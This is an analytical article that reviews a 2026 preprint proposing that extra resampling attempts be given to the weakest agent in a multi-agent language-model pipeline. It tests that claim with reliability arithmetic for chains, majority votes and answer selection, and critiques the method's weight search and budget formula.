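# Do weak agents limit multi-agent AI pipelines? The April 2026 weak-link paper and the evidence around it

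## The paper's claim and the assumption it disputes

A multi-agent system is a group of language models, called agents, that work together on one task. A developer gives each agent its own job, such as planning, writing code or checking, and the agents pass text to one another until they produce an answer. Several such systems were on sale by August 2025, when Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) listed examples including Grok 4 Heavy, which ran several agents in parallel on the same task, and Claude Research, which coordinated several copies of one model. The developer has to decide which agents should get the better model or extra computing time.

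In *Weak-Link Optimization for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Collaboration*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the worst-performing agent in a team holds the whole team back, and that extra computation should therefore go to that agent. Their evidence supports the second claim better than the first. Giving more attempts to the roles that their method rated as weak scored about two points higher on average than spreading the attempts evenly, but they mostly assume that the weak agent is what limits the team.

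Haoyu Bian submitted the paper on 17 April 2026 with six co-authors: Chaoning Zhang, Jiaquan Zhang, Xingyao Li, Yuanfang Guo, Wei Dong and Yang Yang. It is a preprint, and its listing shows only the April date, with no journal, conference or link to code. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments independently.

### One question, four agents

In this literature, an *agent* is a language model with a role, a prompt and sometimes tools such as a search engine. Its output goes to other agents or to the user. The *role* is the job the agent does, whichever model fills it. Two agents can run on the same model and differ only in their instructions. In a *pipeline*, the output of one agent is the input of the next.

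Bian and colleagues demonstrate their method, WORC, on AgentChain, a pipeline of four agents. This invented example illustrates the paper's four roles. A cinema sells 120 tickets at $9 each, a quarter of the buyers return their tickets for half their money back, and a user asks how much the cinema keeps. The first agent collects the facts. The second works out how they relate, finding that 30 buyers get $4.50 each. The third plans to subtract the refunds from total sales. The fourth subtracts $135 from $1,080 and answers $945.

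Now suppose the second agent assumes the refund is the full price. The third agent's plan and the fourth agent's arithmetic are still correct, but the answer comes out as $810. Neither agent can easily catch the mistake, because the third works from the second's account of the problem and the fourth works from the third's plan. A mistake by the first agent is likely to be less harmful because, in the paper's chain, the second agent receives the original question along with the first agent's notes, so it may notice that something is missing.

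The *weak agent* is the one that does its own step worst, either because its model is poor or because its step is hard. The *limiting agent* is the one that would most raise *end-to-end accuracy*, the share of tasks on which the system's final answer is right, if it improved by a given amount. In the cinema example, the fact-collecting agent could make the most mistakes of the four and still lower end-to-end accuracy less than the agent after it. The weak agent may well be the limiting agent in a given system, but that needs evidence.

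WORC handles a weak agent by *resampling*, which means running the same agent again on the same input. Language models usually produce text with some randomness, so five runs of the second agent may give five different readings of the refund. The pipeline must then reduce the five to one by voting, merging or choosing, a step called *aggregation*. AgentChain uses a *judge*, another language model instructed to score each attempt for logic, accuracy and coherence and pass on the best. Resampling with a judge works only if at least one attempt is right and the judge scores it highest, so it doesn't help when the second agent misreads the refund the same way every time.

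AgentChain runs its agents in a fixed order. Many commercial systems instead have an *orchestrator*, an agent that splits up the task, hands out the parts to *sub-agents* and assembles the answer. In Claude Code, a programming tool, the main agent delegates a task when it matches a sub-agent's description, and the sub-agent works independently and returns its results, according to Anthropic's documentation. The software developer Simon Willison gives a similar definition and adds that a sub-agent starts with a fresh context, without the text of the parent agent's conversation. If an orchestrator hands out the wrong sub-problem, no sub-agent can repair the mistake, because even a perfect solution to that sub-problem is of no use.

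### What the paper is arguing against

Bian and colleagues write that researchers tend to make capable agents more capable or suppress unreliable outputs before they do harm. They say that finding and strengthening the agents that limit performance "receive less attention".

That statement describes where researchers put their effort. It doesn't show that anybody believes weak agents are harmless, and Bian and colleagues did not survey researchers or developers about their beliefs. One could infer from the habit a belief that improving the strongest member of a team helps more than improving the weakest. That would be a real assumption, and it would be easy enough to test by giving the same number of extra attempts to the strongest agent in one run and to the weakest in another. The paper contains no such test. It compares WORC with an even spread of attempts and with a fixed rule that also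 favours the two lowest-ranked agents, so none of the three methods favours the strong agents.

The second habit, suppressing unreliable outputs, is also closer to WORC than the contrast suggests, since a judge that keeps one of five attempts discards the other four. However, WORC does this within a single agent's step, and does it more at steps where problems are predicted.

The evidence on what developers actually do is thin and points in no clear direction. In October 2025 Catherine Wu, a product manager at Anthropic, described a Claude Code setting that used Sonnet 4.5 for planning and the smaller Haiku 4.5 for execution, in a passage Willison quotes. This looks like the habit Bian and colleagues object to, since the better model goes to one favoured role. But the advertised benefits were smarter plans and faster results, so speed was part of the motive. A developer may also put the best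 model on planning because the system would otherwise fail there, which is weak-link reasoning.

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) doesn't suggest a settled doctrine either. It tells developers that some teams pick an arrangement because it sounds sophisticated, whether or not it fits their problem. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) warn practitioners against a different assumption, that a team will outperform a well-chosen single model.

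The complaint of neglect also needs some qualification. Two months before the WORC paper, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, called the limitations of weak agents the "main performance bottleneck" in teams that mix strong and weak models. They too said ways of improving the weaker members were lacking. They proposed that the strong agent adjust how much guidance it gives according to how well the weak agent seems to be following.

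Research on why multi-agent systems fail goes back further. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Stoica and colleagues, 2025) assembled more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven popular frameworks and sorted 14 kinds of failure into three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and faulty checking of the work. By May 2026 "failure attribution", or working out what in a system caused a failed run, was prominent enough to appear in the subtitle of a survey, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026). *GBC* (June 2026) sends a measure of the final error backwards through a graph of the system's connections to locate the source, then improves the prompts there. Since there is a fair amount of research on finding the agent at fault, the claim of neglect is most plausible for the narrower task of predicting the weak agent before the run and spending extra computation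 on it.

Bian and colleagues would replace current practice with an old principle, which they call the "Buckets Effect", after the bucket that holds water only up to its shortest stave. *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the chemist Justus von Liebig, whose law of the minimum (1840) held that the scarcest resource limits a plant's growth. Writers on management, economics and education have since borrowed it. Xu and colleagues note that most discussion of it is qualitative and that it has yet to be verified. When they put weaker models into a simulated software team, the weaknesses compounded, and the worst one alone did not determine the result.

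Nobody has documented that the assumption is settled, and the rival principle has long been widely known, so it is too generous to say that the WORC paper "challenges a settled assumption". The paper adds a procedure for acting on the rival principle, with a way to predict which role will be weak on a given task and a rule for how many extra attempts to give it.

### The argument in four premises

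Written out step by step, the argument is this:

1. The agents in a team differ in reliability.
2. The least reliable agent limits the team, because its errors pass down a chain or spoil a vote.
3. A system can identify that agent in advance from features of the task.
4. Extra attempts help more when that agent gets them than when other agents do.

Conclusion: developers should compensate for weak agents instead of only reinforcing strong ones.

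Hardly anyone would dispute premise 1, but the source of the difference matters. In the paper's main experiments, all four agents run on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, so an agent can be weak only because its step is hard or its prompt is bad. Wang and colleagues instead call an agent weak when it runs on a less capable model. A developer can replace a poor model, but a hard step may stay hard even for the best model available, which leaves only more attempts or a different division of the work. An experiment that swaps models therefore does not quite test what WORC does, even though both involve "weak agents".

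Premise 2 makes the general claim about teams and has the least support. It treats the least reliable agent as the limiting one, though the two differed in the cinema example. It also covers both chains, where one uncorrected error can ruin the answer, and votes, where one bad voter among five is usually outvoted and does harm only when the others are divided or share its mistake. A direct test would improve each agent in turn by the same amount and measure which improvement raised end-to-end accuracy most. Bian and colleagues did not do this. Xu and colleagues came closer by weakening one member at a time, and found that the damage depended heavily on which role they weakened.

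Premise 3 is a claim about prediction. Before any agent has worked on the question, WORC assigns each a weight based on how the task looks, and treats the agent with the lowest weight as the weak one. If the weight reflects how well an agent performs its own step, it can identify the weak agent, but to identify the limiting agent it would have to reflect how much the final answer depends on that step. The paper describes the weights sometimes as an agent's performance and sometimes as its contribution, which are different quantities.

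The two-point advantage over an even spread supports premise 4, but not premise 2. A reliable agent has little to gain from a second try, since its first was probably right, while an unreliable one has more room to improve. That alone could make it worthwhile to give the weak roles more attempts, even in a team where no single agent holds back the rest. Premise 2 can also be true when premise 4 is false. An agent may be the bottleneck and yet gain nothing from resampling, because it fails the same way each time or because the judge can't distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones.

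Bian and colleagues argue against reinforcing strengths *alone*, so a developer could accept everything they say and still improve the strong agents as well. Their practical advice is to spend extra attempts on the weak agent. This needs only premises 3 and 4, that a system can identify the weak agent and that extra attempts help more there. Premise 2 explains why this should work, but the advice would be just as good if that explanation turned out to be wrong.

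## What "bottleneck" means in a chain, a vote and a choice among answers

Whether the least reliable agent limits the team, as premise 2 claims, depends on how the system combines the agents' work. Simple arithmetic can settle much of this before any experiment.

Bian and colleagues state the premise in two ways that don't quite agree. They write that a line of reasoning depends on the "compounded reliability" of its components, which suggests that the agents' success rates multiply, so every agent's errors count. But they base the method on the Buckets Effect, in which the shortest stave alone determines how much a bucket holds. They also apply the idea to voting, which follows neither rule.

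The table shows the success rate of a team of three agents, one right 90% of the time and two right 60% of the time, under four ways of combining them, with a random pick for comparison. It also shows the effect of adding ten percentage points to one agent's rate. For now, the figures assume that every output is either right or wrong and that the agents' errors are independent, so one agent's failure on a question makes the others no more or less likely to fail. In a chain, an agent's rate is how often it does its own step correctly when it receives correct input.

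| How the system combines the agents | As they are | Strong agent 10 points better | One weak agent 10 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (strict weakest link) | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Product (a chain) | 32.4% | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| Majority vote | 79.2% | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| Perfect selection of the best answer | 98.4% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Random pick | 70.0% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

Only in the chain should a weak agent get the ten points first.

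### The shortest stave and the chain

Under the minimum rule, the team is only as good as its worst member. Improving the strong agent doesn't help the team, and neither does improving just one of the weak agents, because the other is still at 60%. The developer would have to raise both weak agents to 70% to get the team to 70%.

This is Liebig's law of the minimum, which Carl Sprengel developed and Liebig popularised. Even for crops there is an alternative, Arthur Wallace's "law of the maximum", which multiplies some seventy growth factors together, so that three factors at half strength leave an eighth of the possible growth.

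The psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks in 1972 by how the members' performances combine, and called a task *conjunctive* if every member has to succeed. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, illustrate this with a party of climbers on one rope. The party is only as fast as its slowest climber, which is the minimum rule. But if every climber must also get over a difficult overhang, and their chances of failing are independent, the party's chance of success is the product of the individual chances. A chain of agents resembles the second case more than the first. The three agents all succeed 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32.4% of the time, just over half as often as either weak agent does alone.

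Engineers learned the product rule from the V-1 missile. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, it was reported after the war that the first ten missiles had all been fiascos despite their high-quality parts. The mathematician Robert Lusser, called in as a consultant, worked out that when a system needs every part to function, its reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities. A chain of four agents that are each right 95% of the time is therefore right 81% of the time, even though none of the agents is weak.

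In a chain, a given improvement always helps most when it goes to the least reliable agent, because one agent's extra successes count only when all the others succeed too. Both weak agents succeed together 36% of the time, so raising the strong agent's success rate by ten points raises the chain's by 3.6 points. The strong agent and one weak agent succeed together 54% of the time, so the same increase for the other weak agent adds 5.4 points. In general, the gain per point is the chain's success rate divided by the agent's own.

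So premise 2 holds for a simple chain, although "limits" is a strong word. Improving the strong agent by ten points still helps two-thirds as much as improving a weak one by ten points, whereas under the Buckets Effect it wouldn't help at all. The software-team results of Xu and colleagues also looked more like a product than a minimum.

Under the product rule, repairing one weak agent increases the gain from repairing the next. Raising a weak agent's success rate by ten percentage points adds 5.4 points to the chain's success rate when the other two agents are at 90% and 60%, but 8.1 points when both are at 90%. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), named after the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, describes the same effect among workers. In the economist Michael Kremer's model, a product needs many tasks, and a mistake in any of them can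 ruin it. A skilled worker is therefore worth most among other skilled workers, so firms end up hiring people of similar skill.

### Votes and choices

A majority vote of three is right when at least two agents are right. All three are right 32.4% of the time, the strong agent and exactly one weak agent are right 43.2% of the time, and only the two weak agents are right 3.6% of the time, so the vote is right 79.2% of the time.

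One voter changes the result only when the other two disagree. The two weak agents disagree 48% of the time, so raising the strong agent's accuracy by ten points raises the vote's accuracy by 4.8 points. The strong agent and one weak agent disagree 42% of the time, so the same improvement in the other weak agent adds 4.2 points. Counterintuitively, the strong agent therefore fits the definition of the limiting agent here.

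The weak agents make this team less accurate, since the vote is right 79.2% of the time and the strong agent alone would be right 90% of the time. If the question has only two possible answers, the strong agent is right four times in five when both weak agents disagree with it, yet it is outvoted. Bian and colleagues are right that weak agents can degrade a consensus, but that doesn't mean a developer should improve them first. Both would have to reach 75% accuracy just for the vote to match the strong agent, and dropping them would be much simpler.

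The classic result on voting is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which applies to a majority vote between two options by competent and independent voters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. If each voter is right more often than not, a bigger group is more likely to be right. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of five 68.3%. This is a reason to add voters of similar quality, but it doesn't help in choosing which existing voter to improve.

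Voting works somewhat better on open-ended questions, because two wrong agents may give different wrong answers. If wrong answers never coincide and the system breaks three-way ties at random, the vote's accuracy in the example rises from 79.2% to 85.6%. Improving the strong agent still helps more than improving a weak one.

Selection needs only one of the three agents to be right, provided that something can recognise the right answer. All three fail together 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.6% of the time, so selection succeeds 98.4% of the time. Improving one agent helps only when the other two are wrong. Both weak agents are wrong 16% of the time, while the strong agent and a given weak agent are both wrong 4% of the time. The same ten-point improvement therefore raises the success rate four times as much when it goes to the strong agent as when it goes to a weak one.

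Steiner calls such tasks *disjunctive*. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck distinguish disjunctive tasks with a "eureka effect", where everybody recognises the right solution once somebody finds it, from those without one. They describe a 1954 experiment by Torrance in which three-man US Air Force crews sometimes failed to choose the right solution even though one member had found it before the discussion. This happened in one case out of ten when that member was the pilot, and in a third of cases when he was the gunner, who had the lowest status.

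A judge in an agent system can fail in the same way. If it picks at random, the 98.4% falls to 70%, the average of the three agents. A judge that recognises a right answer on some questions and picks at random on the rest would have to recognise right answers on about 70% of the questions just to equal the strong agent working alone.

In a chain, a vote or a selection, the value of improving an agent is the size of the improvement times the chance that the result depends on that agent. Reliability engineers have had a measure of this since Z. W. Birnbaum proposed one in 1969. Rausand's *Component Importance* describes it as the rate at which the system's reliability changes when one component's reliability changes and the others stay fixed. It also equals the probability that the system is in a state where that component decides the outcome. The measure favours improving the weaker of two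 components if both must work, but the stronger if either is enough. Bian and colleagues list reliability engineering among the fields that have adopted the Buckets Effect, but the engineers' advice to fix the weakest part is meant for systems in series.

Hwang (2005) writes in *A Hierarchy of Importance Indices* that measures like Birnbaum's can show which positions should get the more reliable units and where a fixed budget for improvements should go first. These uses correspond closely to the developer's choices of which agent gets the better model and which gets extra attempts.

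A theorem in *The Reliability of k out of n Systems* (Boland and Proschan, 1982) covers all three cases. It applies to systems of *n* independent components that work if at least *k* of them do. The three-agent chain needs three out of three, the vote two out of three and the selection one out of three. If every component's reliability is above (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), a small improvement helps more when made to the stronger of any two components, and a team with unequal skills beats a team whose members all have the same average skill. If every reliability is below it, both results reverse.

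In a chain, a given gain in accuracy always helps more if it goes to the weaker agent. With perfect selection among answers, it always helps more if it goes to the stronger one. In a vote of three, a developer should improve the weakest agent first if all three are right less than half the time. For example, if the agents are right 40%, 20% and 20% of the time, the vote succeeds 16.8% of the time. Adding ten points to the strongest agent's accuracy raises that to 20.0%, while adding ten points to a weak agent's accuracy raises it to 21.2%.

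### A weak agent that is not the limiting agent

Even a chain has exceptions, as in the cinema example, where a later agent might catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose agent A is right 60% of the time and agent B 80%, and a stage between them repairs 80% of A's errors, while nothing repairs B's. B then receives correct material 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92% of the time, so the chain succeeds 0.92 × 0.8 = 73.6% of the time.

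B is the limiting agent by a wide margin, although A is the weak one. Ten more points for A raise the result only to 75.2%, because the later stage would have repaired most of the errors that A no longer makes. Ten more points for B raise it to 82.8%, which is more than the 80% that a perfect A would give. Ten more points on the repair rate would give 76.8%, so the developer would also do better to improve the repair stage than to improve A.

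If the later stage repairs none of A's errors, improving A helps more than improving B. Improving either helps equally when it repairs one in six, and above that rate, which is far below 80%, improving B helps more. An agent that reads the original question alongside A's notes, as AgentChain's second agent does, might well catch one error in six.

Rausand gives a hardware example with the same structure, in which one component is essential and either of two others can do the remaining job. The importance of one of those two is the probability that the essential component works and the other one doesn't. For agent A that is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which matches the 1.6-point gain from improving A by ten points. Similarly, in Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's climbing example, the party can do better than its weakest member would alone if the better climbers go ahead over the hard passages, fix ropes and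 help the weaker ones up.

The example also shows why the ambiguity of WORC's weights matters. Bian and colleagues say that a weight reflects "marginal contribution". If they meant this in the sense of Birnbaum's measure, favouring the lowest weight would send the extra attempts to A, the agent least worth improving.

### Shared errors, partial answers and unequal costs

This arithmetic assumes that the agents fail independently. Rausand warns that Birnbaum's measure, as the derivative of system reliability with respect to one component's reliability, cannot be used when components are dependent, for example when one cause can make several fail. For voters, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated". Condorcet's theorem implies that large crowds are infallible, and they replace it with a weaker theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still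 better than small groups.

Agents that run on the same model may well find the same questions hard. In the extreme case one could rank all questions from easy to hard, with both weak agents getting the easiest 60% right and the strong agent the easiest 90%. The results then change a great deal:

- The chain succeeds 60% of the time instead of 32.4%. This is exactly the minimum rule, so the Buckets Effect correctly describes a chain whose agents all fail on the same questions.
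- The vote falls from 79.2% to 60%. Ten points for the strong agent now add nothing, because it still has no ally on the harder questions. Ten points for one weak agent bring the vote to 70%.
- Perfect selection falls from 98.4% to 90%, and only improving the strong agent helps.

The advice for the vote has reversed, even though each agent is as accurate as before. Real teams presumably lie somewhere between independence and this extreme, so a developer who knows only the individual success rates can't tell which voter to improve.

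The assumption that outputs are either right or wrong also often fails. A plan may contain one bad step out of six, or a summary may omit a name. Kremer allows for this by defining a worker's skill as the average share of the product's full value that remains after the worker's task. A worker with a skill of 95% may have a 5% chance of ruining the product, or may always reduce its value by 5%. In both cases, the product's expected value is its full value multiplied by the skill of each worker in the chain, as long as mistakes are independent and each removes the same fraction of the value whatever the other workers did.

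Which agent limits a chain can depend on how the answers are scored. Suppose one agent always leaves a small flaw in the answer. If the test demands an exact match, the chain scores zero however good the other agents are, but if the test gives partial credit, the flawed agent looks nearly perfect. Bian and colleagues count exact matches on four of their six benchmarks and use F1, a score that rewards partial overlap with the reference answer, on HotpotQA and LongBench. The limiting agent could differ between these two groups of benchmarks because of the scoring alone.

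A system can also merge partial answers, a combination rule that the table leaves out. If three agents each find some of the ten facts that a user wants, the merged list may be a better answer than any single agent's. A weak agent is then valuable if it finds facts that the others miss, and its average score is a poor measure of that.

Finally, a ten-point improvement costs more for some agents than for others. The strong agent in the example has only ten points left to gain, and the last few may be very expensive or impossible to get. Rausand's "credible improvement potential" accounts for this by replacing each component with the best version one could realistically obtain and comparing the results. Kremer's firms weigh the cost directly, hiring more skill for a task until the extra output no longer exceeds the extra wage.

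An agent's position also affects how many agent runs each success takes. In a variant of Kremer's model, workers act in sequence and can stop when they see that the product is already spoiled. The best workers then go to the last stages, where a mistake destroys the most accumulated work. If the three agents could fill any position in a chain that stops at the first error, the chain would succeed 32.4% of the time in any order, so a comparison of accuracy would show no difference. But it would take about 7.5 agent runs per success with the strong agent first, and about 6.0 with the strong agent last.

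Resampling is naturally measured in extra attempts, so suppose either a weak agent or the strong one gets one more. Assume, generously, that an agent's two attempts fail independently and that a judge always recognises a correct one. A second attempt then raises a weak agent's success rate from 60% to 84%, but the strong agent's only from 90% to 99%. The chain succeeds 45.4% of the time if a weak agent gets the extra attempt and 35.6% if the strong agent does. For the vote, the figures are 89.3% and 83.5%, so helping a weak agent is now better there too. Helping the strong agent remains better only under perfect selection, where it gives 99.8% against 99.4% for helping a weak one.

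If those generous assumptions roughly hold, this is a better argument for WORC's advice than the Buckets Effect, because it applies even in a vote where the strong agent limits the result. Kremer's model rules out this kind of gain by assuming that two mediocre chefs can't replace one good chef.

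## How the paper finds and strengthens the weak agent

WORC has two stages. The first uses a sample of a benchmark's questions to predict which agent will be weak on that kind of task. The second gives that agent more attempts than the others and has a judge choose among those attempts. The second stage is simple and fairly sound, but the first is harder to defend because it isn't clear what the weights it predicts measure.

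### Four roles on one model

The four agents in the cinema example are AgentChain's data collection, problem understanding, step reasoning and problem solving agents. Each does slightly more than the example showed. Besides gathering facts, the data collection agent clarifies what answer is needed and predicts where difficulties may arise. The problem understanding agent also looks for unstated constraints. The step reasoning agent drafts several possible lines of reasoning and selects the most consistent and complete one. The problem solving agent follows that line, writes several candidate solutions and submits one with its reasons.

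The last two agents therefore compare alternatives within a single run, before WORC gives them any extra attempts. On each extra attempt, the step reasoning agent again drafts several plans and chooses one.

Bian and colleagues tried GPT-4o and three other models, but each time they used one model for the whole system, so "weak" in AgentChain always refers to a weak role, not a cheaper model.

### Searching for the weights

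WORC describes a team by a weight vector, which has one number per agent. Each weight is between 0.05 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. If the vector for AgentChain's four agents were (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10), WORC would treat the last agent, which has the lowest weight, as the weak one.

To find the weights for a benchmark, Bian and colleagues look for the vector *X* that gives the highest accuracy *f*(*X*) on a small training sample:

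maximise *f*(*X*), subject to *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ = 1 and 0.05 ≤ *x*ⱼ ≤ 1

They use swarm intelligence algorithms, search methods that imitate flocks or packs of animals. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly moves them towards the best ones found so far, with some randomness so that they don't all get stuck in the same place. The update rule for candidate *i* is:

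new *X*ᵢ = *X*curr + *C*₁(*P*ᵢ − *X*ᵢ) + *C*₂(*G* − *X*ᵢ) + *C*₃(*R* − *X*ᵢ)

Here *X*curr is the most accurate vector known at that point in training, *P*ᵢ is the best vector that candidate *i* has found, *G* is the best that any candidate has found, and *R* is a random vector. The three *C*s set how strongly each one affects the update. After each update, the algorithm forces the weights back into the permitted range and rescales them to sum to 1.

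The main version of the search uses an algorithm modelled on hippopotamus behaviour. With a population of 5 and 3 iterations, it can score only 15 to 20 weight vectors, depending on whether one counts the initial population. It uses 10 examples per dataset.

A judge called EvalAgent guides the search. It scores each agent's output, and WORC divides each score by the total to get a "guidance vector", which it uses in the weight update. Scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3, for example, give (0.31, 0.25, 0.25, 0.19). EvalAgent also rates how well the outputs match the reference answers, and WORC uses that rating to rank the candidate vectors.

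It is unclear what a weight actually does during the search. The objective *f*(*X*) makes sense only if changing an agent's weight can change the system's answers. In a weighted vote it obviously could. But in a chain where each agent runs and hands its output to the next, there is nothing to weight, and the main text doesn't explain the connection. There seem to be three possibilities:

- The weights don't affect the run. Then *f*(*X*) is flat apart from chance, and the search mostly follows the judge's scores.
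- A higher weight gives an agent more attempts. Then the best vector has its highest weights where extra attempts pay most, and WORC's second stage, which favours low weights, sends them to the wrong agents.
- A lower weight gives an agent more attempts, as in the second stage. Then the search is looking for the right thing, but a low weight marks the agent that gains most from help, which contradicts the paper's statement that an agent with a large contribution gets a large weight.

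The first seems most likely, since Bian and colleagues say that the link between weights and performance cannot be implemented directly and needs an external evaluation mechanism, EvalAgent. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) describes a less ambiguous procedure, which adds one component at a time to measure its credit, then concentrates the budget on the component with the *highest* credit.

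### Predicting the weights for a new task

Running a search for every new task would be expensive, so WORC learns to predict the result from the look of the task. It takes a sample of questions, the same number as in the search, and computes a *task signature* with two parts. The first is the average of the questions' text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. The second consists of four statistics:

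- the average length of the questions
- the spread of their lengths
- the average number of entities they mention
- the share of their text made up of arithmetic signs and the words "if" and "because"

These statistics are crude, so the embedding has to capture what they miss. The earlier cinema question, for example, contains no arithmetic signs and neither of the two words, although answering it takes several arithmetic steps.

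A small neural network with two layers then maps the signature to a weight vector. For training, Bian and colleagues run the search on a set of tasks and adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between its predictions *ŵ* and the weights *w*\* that the search found, summed over the tasks *k*:

loss = Σₖ ‖*ŵ*ₖ − *w*\*ₖ‖²

If the search found weights of (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and the network predicts (0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15), that task adds 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 to the loss. The network therefore learns to reproduce the search's weights, including any errors in them. The paper also describes this step as retrieving the best-matching vector from a store of earlier results, which would make it closer to a look-up than a prediction.

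Premise 3 is narrower than it sounds in two ways. First, WORC computes the signature from a sample of questions, so it uses the same agent weights for every question in a benchmark. If the problem understanding agent has the lowest weight on MATH, it gets the most extra attempts on every MATH problem, even those it handles easily. Second, the main search used 10 examples from each dataset, apparently including the six benchmarks in the main results, so WORC had already seen those types of task. The harder claim, that WORC can identify the weak agent on an unfamiliar type of task, depends on separate experiments in which the predictor is trained on one benchmark and tested on another.

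### Handing out the attempts

Once it has the weights, WORC divides a budget of *B* extra attempts among the agents. Agent *i* gets

*m*ᵢ = *B* × exp(τ(1 − *w*ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(τ(1 − *w*ⱼ))

rounded to the nearest whole number. The setting τ controls how strongly the formula favours low weights. When τ is zero every agent gets the same share. With the weights 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, τ = 3 and *B* = 8, the calculation is as follows:

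| Weight | exp(τ(1 − *w*)) | Share of the budget | Attempts before rounding | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6.05 | 15.1% | 1.21 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 8.17 | 20.4% | 1.63 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 11.02 | 27.5% | 2.20 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 14.88 | 37.1% | 2.97 | 3 |

The result depends heavily on τ. With the same weights and budget, τ = 1 gives every agent two attempts, while τ = 10 gives them 0, 1, 2 and 5. Rounding can also push the total over budget. With τ = 3.5 and *B* = 4, the agents get 1, 1, 1 and 2 attempts, a total of 5. The main text gives no values for τ or *B*, so a developer reproducing the method would have to guess both.

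The printed algorithm also rounds down instead of to the nearest whole number, which in the example gives 1, 1, 2 and 2 attempts and leaves two unused. It runs each agent exactly *m*ᵢ times, so an agent whose quota rounds to zero never runs, and in a chain the next agent would get no input. This is presumably a slip in the write-up, since the text calls the attempts "additional". The reader has to assume that every agent runs once anyway, so the four agents in the example run 2, 3, 3 and 4 times.

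An agent makes its extra attempts one after another, and each time it sees its earlier ones. Bian and colleagues say this gives the repetition "experiential guidance" instead of leaving it random. When the agent has used up its quota, AgentChain's judge, which is named VoteAgent but doesn't hold a vote, picks one output for the next agent.

WORC sets all the quotas from the weights before the run. *AgentTTS* (2025) instead tries different budgets for the stages of a task and learns from the results. It found that the budget for an earlier stage affects the best budget for later ones. WORC's formula can represent this interaction only through the weights.

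### When another attempt helps

Suppose that an agent does its step correctly with probability *p* and that its attempts are independent. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one is right with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent that is right 20% of the time has a 49% chance of producing at least one correct output in three attempts. If its success rate is zero, the chance stays at zero however often the agent runs.

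If an agent has probability *p* of being right on each attempt, one more attempt after *k* attempts adds *p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ to its chance of success. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) points out that this gain is largest at intermediate difficulty. A second attempt adds 25 percentage points for an agent that is right half the time, but only 9 for one that is right 90% or 10% of the time. Bae studied how to divide attempts among separate questions and tested the common rule that harder questions should get more. On workloads that the model mostly solved, the best published version of the rule achieved at least half of the possible gain over dividing attempts evenly. On hard workloads it achieved at most 13%, even when given each question's true success rate, because it gave attempts to questions that the model would almost never solve.

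The objection doesn't carry over directly to WORC's rule, which looks similar but targets weak agents instead of hard questions. The success rates of agents in a chain multiply instead of adding up like the benefits from separate questions. If a perfect judge picks between the attempts, a second attempt raises an agent's success rate from *p* to *p*(2 − *p*), which multiplies the chain's success rate by 2 − *p*. That factor is 1.1 for an agent that is right 90% of the time, 1.4 for one at 60% and 1.9 for one at 10%. The weakest agent in a chain should therefore get the first extra attempt, even if it almost always fails.

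It shouldn't get all of them, though, because each further attempt helps less. Suppose four agents are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, each runs once, and the developer has four extra attempts to give out:

| Extra attempts, from the strongest agent to the weakest | Chain's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30.2% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 72.6% |
| 0, 0, 2, 2 | 65.6% |
| 0, 1, 1, 2 (the best split) | 73.6% |

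Here the best split is only one point better than an even spread, and concentrating on the two weakest agents is much worse than both. In the paper's experiments, a fixed rule that concentrated on the weakest agents did slightly better than an even spread, so the success rates there may have been more unequal than in this example. WORC's formula can produce the best split, but only with a suitable τ. If the weights are proportional to the success rates, τ = 13 gives exactly 0, 1, 1 and 2, while τ = 3 gives an even spread.

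All this assumes that an agent is equally likely to answer every question correctly. If its chances vary, its average success rate is a poor guide to how much repetition will help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% on MATH problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

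This can reverse WORC's advice. Suppose the weak agent always does its step correctly on 60% of questions and never on the rest, while a strong agent has a 90% chance of success on every question. A second attempt raises the strong agent's success rate to 99% but doesn't help the weak agent. The extra attempts should go to agents that fail intermittently, which may not be the weak ones. A developer would have to run the same agent several times on the same question to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

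A right attempt also helps only if the judge can recognise it. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of problems with at least one right answer rose above 95% as the number of samples grew, but the success of voting and of selection by a scoring model levelled off at around 100 samples. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) concluded that imperfect checkers could limit what extra computation achieves.

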